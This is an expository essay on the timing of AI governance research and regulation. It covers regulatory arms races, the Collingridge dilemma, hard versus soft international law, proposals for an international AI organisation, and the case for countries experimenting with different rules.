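# Early AI governance research, the timing of regulation, and the risk of a regulatory arms race

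## The question, and what a regulatory arms race means

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies could regulate artificial intelligence (AI) or coordinate their policies on it. Researchers might compare ways of licensing AI systems, for example, but they don't make the rules. People in the field disagree about when this research is most useful. Some think it should come early, before governments have committed to an approach.

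In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) proposed an international AI organisation that would engage governments "before states develop their own, diverging policies", because a government may find it politically damaging to reverse a policy. If they are right, early work could spare countries much of the effort of finding out separately, often through their own mistakes, which rules work. It could also prevent later rivalry between governments defending incompatible rules they have already passed.

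"Early" here means early in lawmaking, not necessarily early in the technology's life. A parliament can leave a mature technology alone for decades or legislate for one that barely exists. The window that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind has partly closed since 2020, because the European Union has passed its AI Act, but governments have yet to commit themselves on many questions about AI.

Early research, early cooperation between governments and early binding regulation can each happen without the others, though arguments about this claim often conflate them. For example, two governments can agree to accept each other's safety certificates when nobody has studied whether the certificates are reliable, and a parliament can pass a binding law within weeks of a scandal without commissioning research or consulting neighbouring countries.

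Someone can consistently want the research and oppose the binding law. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* states a preference of that kind in its title. It cites a May 2024 roadmap from the US Senate's AI working group as a sign that lawmakers were concentrating on regulation to support innovation instead of investment in research into AI's risks. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want research and cooperation immediately and binding rules later, if at all. Their proposed organisation would start informally and work through soft law, meaning recommendations, guidelines and standards that influence conduct without legal force. One reason they give is that AI is too new for anyone to anticipate the range of problems well enough to draft a treaty. The objection that early binding rules rest on poor information therefore doesn't affect most of their proposal. It applies mainly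 to their expectation that the soft rules would eventually become binding.

### Three forms of regulatory arms race

In a regulatory arms race, governments shape their rules mainly in reaction to rivals. Some reaction is normal, since every government copies some of what its neighbours do. A rough test is whether a government would have made much the same rule if the rival had not existed. Outsiders can seldom apply this test directly, because a minister who legislates to forestall another country will still talk about protecting the public. Outsiders therefore have to infer the motive from timing and from officials' unguarded remarks.

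Governments may race to regulate AI first, hoping that others will have to follow their template. In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, Smuha (2021) calls this a "race to AI regulation". In a hypothetical example, a country rushes through a licensing law for AI medical tools in March, before its health agency has tested any, because its neighbour has a bill planned for June.

Governments may also race to weaken their rules. One government might halve the safety trials it requires of driverless lorries to keep a manufacturer from leaving, and a neighbouring country might respond by abolishing its own trials. This is a race to the bottom, and its mechanism is well known outside AI. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how a company that moves to a lightly regulated country shares some of its gains with the host through jobs and exports. This gives the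 host a reason to relax its rules further while other countries bear the cost. Their example is Ireland, which courted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation inside the EU and prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a different motive, fear. Governments drop safeguards because they believe oversight would give a hostile power the lead in AI, and when they all do so, they all face the same dangers. Abiri argues that the lead would not last anyway, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is good evidence that leads are short, but it doesn't show whether lighter rules produced the lead in the first place. For evidence of the motive, Abiri relies heavily on speeches and company submissions, such as Vice President Vance's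 warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Speeches are decent evidence of how politicians justify a decision but weaker evidence of why they made it. Abiri also thinks that companies promote the race story to avoid accountability.

Finally, governments may use rules as weapons, valuing them for the damage they do to a rival. For example, a government might ban foreign chatbots from its schools, citing a privacy defect, in retaliation for a tariff on its steel. In a real case from trade, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* from the Washington think tank CSIS, China answered the American tariffs of April 2, 2025 by adding several rare earths to its export-control list. It then stopped rare earth exports entirely in mid-May after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on a Huawei AI chip. The controls affected every importing country,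 including those not involved in the dispute. The Hoover Institution's *How China's Antitrust Tactics Undermine US Tech Leadership* accuses Beijing of using competition law against American interests in retaliation for semiconductor restrictions. These cases show that states will use regulatory powers this way. It is less clear whether they would do the same with AI safety rules, since most safety rules, unlike export controls, are not meant to put pressure on foreigners.

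A single remedy is unlikely to fix all of this. An agreed minimum standard could stop two countries undercutting each other on lorry trials, but it would do little about the chatbot ban, because a government could defend the ban as stricter than the minimum.

Differences between countries' rules do not always indicate a race. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes of competition over technology rules: local regimes that coexist peacefully, as in consumer protection; negotiated harmonisation; the spread of one large market's rules because companies find it cheaper to build a single product; and fragmentation, in which each country insists on its own law regardless of the consequences. For AI, they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation.

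### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Most discussion of when to regulate a technology goes back to David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that in the early stages, when society could still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

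The dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it into products, used it widely and rearranged their lives around it. By then, firms, workers and customers have a stake in keeping it as it is. Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* illustrates both problems with the motor car. A British Royal Commission examined the dangers of cars in 1906 and thought the main one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments that try to cut them meet economic and political resistance.

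People who want early action tend to cite the power problem, and people who want delay cite the information problem, so both can draw on Collingridge. But laws, like technologies, become harder to change once they are established. Companies buy compliance systems, agencies hire staff and lawyers specialise, until even a mediocre rule has people with an interest in keeping it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith fear that early national policies will cause this kind of lock-in. A hasty binding law can therefore suffer from both halves of the dilemma, since legislators write it without enough information and their successors struggle to change it.

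Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to prefer decisions that society can correct, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. He recommended keeping several technical options alive, avoiding heavy fixed investment where the cost of correction is unknown, and looking for a low "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He also thought that knowledge of similar past decisions could help people avoid big mistakes even when they knew little about the technology in front of them. Early governance research can contribute most here, because researchers can already study treaties, licensing agencies and failed bans, however AI develops.

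He listed competition, between nation-states as well as firms, among the obstacles to correction. Rivals focus on moving faster along the same course and stop examining alternatives. A regulatory arms race would then make the power problem worse, even if it produced no bad rules.

His answer has critics. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, points out that designers need some foresight about what may go wrong before they can build in the right kind of flexibility, which brings the information problem back. In practice, flexibility is often reduced to a periodic review. Adaptable design also can't remove dangers that come from a technology's core capability, such as the threat that a large quantum computer would pose to current encryption. De Jong suggests matching the inquiry to the technology's stage of development. While a technology is immature, scholars would examine the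 promises people make for it, who makes them and on what assumptions, and leave detailed assessment of consequences until there is something to assess. On that view, early forecasts of particular AI harms deserve more suspicion than early work on institutions.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, tests the dilemma against four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but often manageable. A new engine emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can foresee much of the harm. Civil aviation and nuclear power can fail in complicated ways, but relatively few, technically competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in layers of protection. According to the article, trouble is more likely where the cause of harm is itself newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people and politics respond, or where the technology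 is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. AI fits that last description well. The article also notes that rules for cars and factories lagged behind the damage before catching up, which counts as success only if the damage in the meantime was neither sudden nor irreversible.

That lag is called the pacing problem. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, define it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Zhao (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, argues that both national and global policymakers face this problem with AI, at a time when national approaches are diverging.

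The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma have different remedies, though writers sometimes treat them as the same thing. A parliament that could legislate in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but it would know no more about the harms and might only put its mistakes into law sooner. Carvão and colleagues warn of this risk when they say that prescriptive mandates can freeze early assumptions into law.

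### Four tests of a rule

Judging whether early work improves or spoils regulation requires a standard of good regulation, and there is no accepted one for AI. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the missing definition of "regulatory adequacy" among the gaps in the subject. The criteria used in the following chapters are how far a rule reduces the harm it targets, what it costs, how easily a government can revise it, and how well it fits with other countries' rules.

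Regulation is usually judged by its effect and its cost. Carvão and colleagues call it regulatory failure when an intervention misses its stated objectives or does net social harm. Cost includes the useful products that never appear, which are hard to count. Ease of revision is Collingridge's control cost applied to a statute. Erdélyi and Goldsmith likewise judge the quality of regulation by the whole process, from noticing a problem through supervision and enforcement to later adaptation. The text of the rule is only a small part of that process.

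Fit matters because divergent laws burden both companies and users. Lancieri and colleagues note that companies spend time finding out what each law requires and lose economies of scale when they adapt products, and that users lose benefits when a network splits into regional versions. Laws can fit well without being identical. American and European consumer laws differ, but firms sell many of the same goods under both by changing the warranties and disclosures.

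A rule that does well on one test may do badly on another. A treaty can align national rules but be very hard to amend, because its parties have to agree again. Soft law is easy to change but easier for companies and states to ignore. Erdélyi and Goldsmith concede this weakness and think it is worth accepting at the start.

### Where the positions part

Advocates of early coordination want governments to find common ground before national rules become established, because established rules are harder to undo. Advocates of regulatory experiment reply that countries learn more by comparing different rules in practice than by agreeing early on one that may be wrong. A third camp would wait until harms are visible, because they think earlier rules tend to be poorly targeted and alarming forecasts lead to exaggerated news coverage and bad law. Others want governments to fund research, build expertise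 and draft options now, but legislate only when the evidence calls for it.

Some of this disagreement is about values, especially how much weight to give irreversible harm, but much of it is about facts. Do lawmakers use early research, or do they ignore it and write laws in response to crises? Does public alarm produce better rules or worse ones? Were governments able to correct their early rules on genetic engineering and embryo research once they knew more? Has early international agreement ever kept national laws consistent in data protection, aviation or atomic energy? Have governments competing over AI rushed their rules, weakened them or used them against rivals?

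## The case for international coordination before national rules are fixed

Erdélyi and Goldsmith first published their proposal in 2018, when governments were writing strategies to promote AI but had made few rules for it. They argue that AI has effects across borders, so one country's rules, or lack of them, affect people in other countries. Governments that regulate separately will tend to regulate differently, and anyone subject to two regimes has to deal with the conflicts between them. People then come to see national law as the wrong tool and press for international rules, but by that time governments have policies of their own that they cannot withdraw without political damage. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore conclude that coordination should start before those policies exist.

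In *Regulation*, a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, Erdélyi (2018) adds an economic argument. Governments have little reason to consider the gains or losses their rules cause abroad. If all affected countries coordinated, they would take these effects into account, and Erdélyi hopes coordination would also keep AI from worsening economic inequality worldwide.

Some of these steps are much better supported than others. An AI service open to anyone online clearly has effects across borders, though this is less true of software that a city uses to schedule its buses. National rules often conflict, but they don't have to, as the American and European consumer laws in the previous chapter show. The argument for haste depends mostly on the claim about political damage, which has the least evidence behind it. The 2018 paper gives no example of a government that tried to withdraw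 a technology policy and suffered politically for it.

At least one recent case, however, suggests that a new government can drop its predecessor's rule quite easily. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reports that the Biden administration adopted export controls in January 2025 on the weights of some advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. But the rule was only months old and few companies had adapted to it, so the case is weak evidence about laws that firms and agencies have lived with for years. Rules probably become harder to reverse as they age. If so, governments have somewhat longer to coordinate than the 2018 paper suggests.

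### How international rules take hold, and how they fail

The proposal rests on a theory of transnational lawmaking by the scholars Terence Halliday and Gregory Shaffer. They use the term "transnational legal order" for a set of formal norms, together with the associated organisations and people, that shapes how law is understood and practised in many countries. In their account, each country enacts international rules in its own way, courts and agencies apply them, and people who dislike the result take the dispute back to the international level. This cycle can repeat several times before a norm settles.

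Suppose an international body recommends that companies test AI hiring tools for bias. Erdélyi and Goldsmith use the theory to identify three ways such an effort can go wrong.

The parties may disagree about what the problem is. A labour ministry might see discrimination while an industry ministry sees a shortage of reliable software, and each diagnosis favours different rules and interests. Halliday and Shaffer call this a diagnostic struggle.

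In the theory, actor mismatch occurs when influential people at home took no part in the negotiations or lost the argument there. For example, a national employers' federation that nobody consulted could reject the recommendation as illegitimate and persuade its parliament to ignore it.

Negotiators may also be able to agree only on vague wording. If an agreement requires "appropriate testing", one country may require an outside audit and another only a signed form. National rules would then conflict again, and each country could cite the agreement in support of its own.

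According to the theory, international norms are more likely to succeed when respected parties adopt them through a fair procedure, when their meaning is clear, and when intermediaries who know both the national and the international side introduce them. The most important condition is that a norm fits the receiving country's institutions, culture and existing plans for reform. Powerful states usually decide the outcome of struggles over norms, but rules they impose by coercion tend to be symbolic and short-lived.

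The theory gives good reasons to begin international talks early, but fewer reasons to conclude an agreement early. A country without an AI policy has the advantage of fewer established arrangements that could conflict with an international norm. But the early years are also when people disagree most about what the problem is, and when many of those whom AI will affect have not yet organised and so have no one to represent them in negotiations. Negotiators who know little are also more likely to settle for vague wording.

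### Six choices between hard and soft law

The 2018 paper uses a definition of hard and soft law from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal to decide what kind of organisation AI needs. Law can be harder or softer in three respects: how precise its rules are, how binding they are, and whether a third party such as a court has authority to interpret and apply them. A binding treaty with exact limits and its own tribunal is hard in all three respects, while one with vague language and no tribunal is soft in two.

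Erdélyi and Goldsmith then go through six trade-offs and ask which side AI falls on.

| Trade-off | Hard law suits | Soft law suits | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment or flexibility | Issues on which parties largely agree, or where violations are hard to detect | Issues that may change | Violations would be hard to detect, but the problems are too new for binding terms |
| Delegated power or state autonomy | Issues where cheating is likely and needs oversight | States that want to keep control | A strong authority will probably become necessary, but states won't accept one yet |
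| Shared or closely held information | Agreements whose members must expose violations | Small groups that guard what they know | States will be secretive until there is a treaty to check |
| Low costs later or low costs now | Recurring, clear-cut issues | Urgent issues, or ones without consensus | The response must be quick and consensus is remote |
| Large or minimal administration | Complex work among many parties | A forum for discussion | Start small and expand if binding rules arrive |
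| Routine or uncertainty | Familiar problems | New and complex problems | Uncertainty is extreme |

All six favour soft law at the start, but often reluctantly. On delegated power, the paper says that an organisation able to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better but is not politically feasible. The case for starting with soft law is therefore partly that nobody knows enough to write good binding rules, and partly that governments don't agree on what they want. Knowledge should improve with time, but governments may still disagree, in which case the organisation would remain limited to soft law and never acquire the oversight that its proposers think indispensable in the long run.

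The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Organization would rest on member governments' shared understanding of its purpose, without a founding treaty, and would have little administration of its own. Officials, companies and academics would meet there to discuss AI policy and draft soft law for national governments to use. In *Regulation*, Erdélyi adds that a neutral country should host it and suggests New Zealand or Australia. Until governments were ready, the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium, could take on some self-regulatory functions internationally. This would be fast, but it would also let the companies draft the initial rules.

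Informal international bodies can succeed, whether or not they later become formal. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began as an informal arrangement and gradually became the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has stayed informal and still shapes banking rules. In chemical and biological weapons control, an informal group of states called the Australia Group works alongside a formal treaty organisation. These cases don't show how often informal bodies succeed, because the paper leaves out those that faded away.

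### What the later versions changed

The 2018 paper cited the turmoil in financial markets as a warning about unprepared regulators and concluded, "We must get it right the first time." That is in some tension with a plan to start softly and learn along the way, and the 2020 version omits the sentence.

The larger change is that Erdélyi and Goldsmith now thought it "counterproductive" to add a new organisation if an existing one could do the job. Several bodies had taken up AI in two years, and the pair considered four. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had published AI principles and opened a policy observatory, but it didn't represent the whole world. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had nearly universal membership and an apparently narrower project on AI ethics. A roundtable in Dubai was outside the West but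 brand new. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which France and Canada had announced in 2018, still had no clear structure or mandate.

The 2020 version also adds a part on communication. Businesses tend to see regulation as hostile. Governments lack technical knowledge, and ministries and companies often haven't heard of academic results that would solve their problems. According to the paper, officials and researchers regularly make proposals about AI without consulting technical experts, and some are infeasible. This argument for early work is more modest than the one about lock-in, and in some ways more convincing, because it holds whether or not governments ever agree on common rules.

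The 2022 journal version keeps the main proposal. Erdélyi and Goldsmith add a simplified impact assessment of different institutional designs. They also count agency problems among the difficulties of regulating AI. These problems arise when regulators acting for the public have interests of their own.

Governments have since followed the 2020 advice in one respect, by merging GPAI with the OECD's AI policy work in July 2024. The OECD counted 44 members in the combined partnership before Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The think tank Brookings concludes that having a good idea with political ambition behind it is very different from doing the administrative work of setting up an international body. The United Nations has also created its own scientific panel on AI, which first met in July 2026, so international AI governance still has no undisputed central body.

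### What the argument takes for granted

Coordination requires willing governments. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argued in 2018 that no state can escape the changes AI will bring, so states "will probably wish to cooperate sincerely". This doesn't follow, because two countries can face the same technology with opposite interests, especially if one expects to lead in it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also predict strong incentives to cheat as AI shifts the balance of power. In *The case for a global AI framework*, Erdélyi concedes that without the will to coordinate "even the best regulatory arrangements will be useless".

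Early experience was discouraging. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, an informal body with modest powers. The United States, the country that mattered most, vetoed even this at the G7 in 2019. The negotiations moved to the OECD, where the panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

Chesterman notes that the word "we" appears more than 400 times in Matthijs Maas's recent book on global AI governance. Chesterman objects that explaining why "we" need international rules doesn't explain why the people with the power to make them would do so. He argues that major change in international institutions takes a crisis: the First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and the atomic bomb to the International Atomic Energy Agency. When the UN discussed AI at a summit in 2024, there was little appetite for anything ambitious and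 even less money. The claim that change takes a crisis is probably too strong, since Chesterman himself cites an exception, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which was agreed quickly and was arguably very successful. The claim also applies better to powerful organisations than to the informal forum proposed in 2018, which could start without a crisis.

Chesterman's other point, which is harder to answer, is that private companies decide which frontier systems to build, what safeguards to add and when to release them. An agreement between governments binds those companies only if a government turns it into domestic law. The proposal would invite companies into the organisation, which would give it better information but would not oblige them to do anything.

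The argument also depends on research uncovering interests that governments share. Sometimes it will, for instance where several countries want the same test for the same defect. But research can also deepen disagreement by showing governments who stands to lose from a rule. Chesterman observes that in the long UN talks on autonomous weapons, states better able to deploy such weapons were less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Some differences also have little to do with missing knowledge, so more research on AI is unlikely to resolve them. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces three approaches back to internet policy, with the United States deferring to companies, the EU protecting rights and China insisting on state control.

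A defender might reply that this is why the talks should come early, before countries know whether they will be winners or losers. That argument is sound for a very new technology, but it was already weak for AI in 2020, when a few states and companies were well ahead of everyone else.

### Slow, brittle and exclusive institutions

The remaining assumption is that an early agreement will not itself be a mistake that is hard to undo. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, test the idea of a central AI organisation against the history of other international regimes, mainly in trade and the environment. They see advantages in a central body. It has more political weight, as when environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the WTO, and it saves states the expense of supporting many overlapping secretariats.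 But they worry about how long such bodies take to create, how badly they adapt, and whom they leave out.

International coordination has a poor record on speed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Tariff negotiations among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. During such a long delay, the leading states and companies can establish their own practices as the norm.

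Most of these examples are treaties, whereas a body that issues guidelines needs no ratification. Cihon and colleagues accept that informal institutions can move faster, but they mean small groups of like-minded members, and the organisation proposed in 2018 is supposed to serve the whole world. GPAI was also informal, and it still lacked a clear mandate two years after its announcement. Soft law avoids the wait for ratification, but many governments must still agree, and the full delay returns if members later want to make the rules binding.

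Cihon and colleagues call central institutions brittle because the features that keep them stable also keep them from adapting. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. A single body is also a convenient target for lobbyists, though a scattered system favours powerful parties, since only they can afford to send people to every forum. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad structure may be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because a flagship AI organisation that failed publicly could discredit better proposals that came after it, and one that failed quietly but stayed in existence could obstruct them.

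Proposed remedies include regular renegotiation, clauses that make an agreement expire unless its members renew it, and a modular design that lets members add or replace parts. These fit easily into a soft-law body and address much of the objection. However, a government that expects the common standard to lapse in five years has less reason to build its own law around it, which undermines the goal of consistent national laws.

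The remedies also do little about a subtler kind of lock-in that Cihon and colleagues describe. The Montreal Protocol took its approach of targets and timetables from an earlier convention on air pollution. Kyoto took it from Montreal, and most countries still frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement that way. Negotiators chose the earlier model because it was familiar, though nothing required them to. An early AI guideline could shape later law in the same way, for better or worse, even if it bound no one and expired on schedule.

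Early agreements can also contain plain errors. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that turned out to be a serious problem for the climate. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what happens when no central authority reconciles one treaty with another. It can also be read as a warning about early agreement, because the parties took nearly three decades to amend the protocol. Still, they did amend it, and the protocol protected the ozone layer in the meantime. Waiting for full knowledge would have delayed that protection.

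The worry about exclusion comes from a trade-off between wide membership and demanding rules. A central body will probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Negotiators of the Paris Agreement chose wide membership, and included few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. A body that chooses strict rules will start with few members, and countries that join later will find rules that the first members wrote for their own circumstances. For AI, this would affect most of the world. A 2024 UN count, which Chesterman cites, found that only the seven members of the G7 took part in all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states took part in none. The theory behind the 2018 proposal implies that those hundred states have good reason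 to treat the results as illegitimate.

Soft law helps here because guidelines are easy to join. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, although the United States, which rejoined the agency in 2023, had not adopted it by early 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Human rights law began in a similar way, with broad participation and weak obligations, and became more demanding over the twentieth century. That precedent supports starting with broad participation, though such a pace is slow for a technology that changes every few months. Fragmentation excludes people too, because poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend a dozen parallel meetings. Leaving AI to many bodies would therefore not obviously serve latecomers better.

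Cihon and colleagues propose a middle course: willing countries sign separate agreements on parts of a problem. For military AI, that could mean one treaty on testing standards, another on liability and a third on limits to use, so that a major power could join some without accepting all. This would get more done than waiting for a comprehensive agreement, but it gives up much of the consistency that early coordination was meant to secure. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a longer article on the same question, applies the trade-offs to machines that could outperform people at every task and also finds that the outcome depends on the design of the institution. Both articles recommend watching whether existing bodies begin to coordinate on their own before committing to a central one.

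International AI governance has mostly spread across many bodies. By 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought the search for a single institution had faded and expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping organisations with none in charge. The Council on Foreign Relations describes 2025 as the year when the debate turned from international coherence to regulatory fragmentation. Carnegie nevertheless recommends starting with non-binding agreements and negotiating shared principles from the outset, so that the various bodies don't contradict one another. This is close to the informal stage of the 2018 plan, but without the lead organisation. That absence matters most when governments are in conflict, because a state that dislikes one forum can move to another or set up a rival. Carnegie considers this especially likely between the United States and China.

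## The case for letting countries try different rules

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and countries may find out sooner by trying different ones than by all trying the same one. This is a good reason to welcome differences between national rules, though most writers who favour international coordination regard them as a drawback. The Council on Foreign Relations says that fragmentation "is not a failure", but its advice is mainly for companies that have to deal with it.

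Smuha traces the idea of regulatory competition to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through their local policies. Families that want good schools and accept high taxes move to one town, while those that want low taxes move to another. A town that serves nobody well loses people and has a reason to change. If rules work like products, competition between governments should gradually select better rules.

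Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court made a related argument in 1932 that doesn't require anyone to move. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Cai and Treisman (2007) write in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that lawyers and judges have since used this remark to defend state control of matters as different as medical marijuana and jury procedure.

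Suppose three countries want to prevent hiring software from discriminating. One requires an outside audit, another makes employers tell applicants that software screened them, and the third relies on its existing discrimination law. After a few years they can compare results. If all three had agreed on audits and audits missed the problem, all three would have a bad rule and no evidence on whether disclosure works better. Smuha says that if a harmonised rule is a mistake, "we would get it wrong across the globe". Correcting it would also take another international agreement.

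Countries also have different needs. Smuha cites research suggesting that AI may do more social harm in low- and middle-income countries, partly because more of their jobs are easy to automate. A common rule that rich countries drafted for themselves could suit poorer countries badly.

### Smuha's five conditions

Competition between governments improves rules only under certain conditions. In 2021, before most binding AI laws, Smuha took five such conditions from the literature and examined whether AI meets them.

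Countries can try different rules only if their governments are free to make their own. Smuha found that they were, since no international body could impose binding obligations on them. This is still true of the major powers, although EU members are now bound by the AI Act.

Governments and companies also need to know how well each country's rules work. The rules are so complicated, and interact with so many other laws, that those who can afford a team of specialised lawyers have a large advantage in finding out. International inventories of AI policies, such as the OECD's, help somewhat, but they mainly record the rules rather than their results.

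Governments must be able to switch quickly when a better rule appears. Smuha thinks states are worse at this than Tiebout's towns, especially in the EU, where a revision needs cooperation among 27 countries. Speed also depends on the kind of rule, because an agency can usually amend its own regulations faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

The case for letting countries try different rules assumes that companies can move easily between them. Smuha doubts that they can, because AI companies depend on factories or energy-hungry data centres, and many countries are making immigration harder. But a company may not have to move much. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google Books, for which Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then offered the service in Europe without becoming liable there for the scanning.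 An AI developer could similarly train a model in one country and sell it in another.

Finally, a country's rules must not do much harm elsewhere. Smuha argues that a government with lax rules usually exposes its own citizens to the consequences, which gives it a reason to tighten those rules. This incentive fails for systems that a country uses only abroad, for example to interfere in foreign elections or carry out cyberattacks. It also fails if a government doesn't value what stricter rules would protect, such as privacy, or doesn't notice a slow harm, such as damage to the environment.

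Smuha doubts that the conditions hold and finds little empirical evidence either way. Of these conditions, easy movement is essential to Tiebout's argument but not to Brandeis's, since a labour ministry can copy another country's audit rule without any company relocating. Tiebout's families chose the policies they would live under. In AI, companies can move but most of the people their products affect cannot, so easy movement may even make things worse. Learning from different rules depends mainly on good information and the ability to change course, and governments could improve both by publishing comparable results and leaving technical details to agencies.

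### When one country moves first

Smuha also describes how one country's rule can spread before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose country A requires AI products to pass a safety test, and its companies learn to pass it. Companies in country B that export to A must also pay to meet the requirement, while competitors that sell only in B don't. The exporters therefore lobby B's government to require the same test at home. B ends up with a rule that A designed, and B's other companies have to catch up with competitors in A that paid to comply long before.

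This works only if A has a large market that is open to foreign trade. The EU has one, and Smuha thinks other countries copied its data protection law partly to gain access to its 500 million consumers.

The mechanism is a problem for supporters of experimentation because it favours the rule that a large market adopted first, whatever its quality. B's government responds to exporters' costs and may never check whether the test made anyone safer. A government that expects others to copy its rule also has a reason to legislate before it has finished studying the problem. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasts the hope that the EU's AI Act will set the global standard with a view of it as one approach among several, where the EU and other jurisdictions can learn from each other.

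Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread in this way. When the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched its iPhones worldwide, starting with the iPhone 15. No other government cared enough about the old connector to object, but governments care a great deal about AI. Companies can also stay away, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report in a summary of their work that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. If they are right, different rules will coexist for long enough to compare.

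### Whether competition is desirable

In 2021, Smuha did not see a full race to the bottom, partly because governments and companies had begun to treat trustworthy AI as a commercial advantage. The evidence includes a Capgemini study in which consumers were more loyal to companies they considered ethical in their use of AI, and more willing to spend money with them. The study is fairly weak evidence, since people often tell researchers they would pay for ethical products and then buy cheaper ones.

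Smuha argues that governments should converge on some rules and compete on others. Common rules would give people basic safeguards wherever they live and reduce the temptation for governments to undercut one another. But negotiators seeking consensus may settle on whatever the least protective government will accept, and the agreement may not survive a change in political relations. Smuha therefore recommends "co-opetition", a term from the legal scholars Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin. Governments would agree on common rules where lax regulation in one country harms others, compete elsewhere, and remain free to exceed the common minimum.

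Experiments also need time, and their failures must be tolerable. A town that sets its taxes badly can change them next year, but a country that tries a weak rule for medical AI may leave patients with the wrong diagnosis. Smuha's division of labour is sensible, but it will be hard to apply to software that anyone can use online. Countries can reasonably try different rules for hiring tools, because a biased one does its damage mostly where the employer is, even if the vendor is foreign. A system that helps criminals break into computers is a poor subject for experiment, because the victims may be anywhere.

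### Why separate experiments may teach too little

Countries may run too few experiments even when failure would be harmless. Suppose a trial of audits for hiring software costs 3 and yields information worth 2 to each of four countries. The trial is well worth running because together they gain 8, but no country will pay for it alone, since that country would spend 3 to get 2.

If the four countries split the bill equally, each pays 0.75 and comes out 1.25 ahead. Each would do even better by what economists call free-riding, which here means leaving the other three to pay 1 apiece and getting information worth 2 for nothing. If three countries reason this way, the fourth faces the whole bill and the trial doesn't happen.

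The countries can solve the problem by sharing the trial's cost and results, without adopting a common AI law. Even two of them could profit from a trial if each paid 1.5. A large country might also go ahead alone if the information were worth, say, 4 to it, but it would probably design the trial around its own problems.

Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, show that free-riding can distort the kind of experiments governments run as well as their number. Their basic model has two districts, which could equally be two countries. Each chooses a policy and then decides whether to try to improve it, at cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and success adds 1 to the policy's value. After both have seen the results, each keeps its own policy or adopts the other's.

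Suppose an experiment has a probability of success *p* of 0.5 and a cost *k* of 0.4. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. If a neighbour with identical needs is already experimenting, a second attempt helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The district's expected gain is then 0.25, less than the cost, so it waits to see what the neighbour finds. But both districts could use the result, so the second attempt is worth 0.5 to the pair, more than it costs. In general, a second attempt is worth making for the pair when 2*p*(1−*p*) > *k*, but the district will make it only when *p*(1−*p*) > *k*.

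Districts with different needs free-ride less, because each finds the other's policy less useful. A district can therefore get its neighbour to do some of the experimenting by choosing a policy that the neighbour won't want to copy. Callander and Harstad find that districts do this, even though each ends up testing a policy it likes less than its favourite. They would do better jointly by testing policies closer to each other's needs. The distortion grows as the districts become more alike, so it is worst between those that could learn most from each other.

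A government could produce the same effect in AI by tying its audit rule to a national register that no other country has. In the model, governments have an incentive to do this, but that is not evidence that they do. Perhaps more often, officials design a rule for domestic use without thinking about foreigners, and the rule is just as hard to copy.

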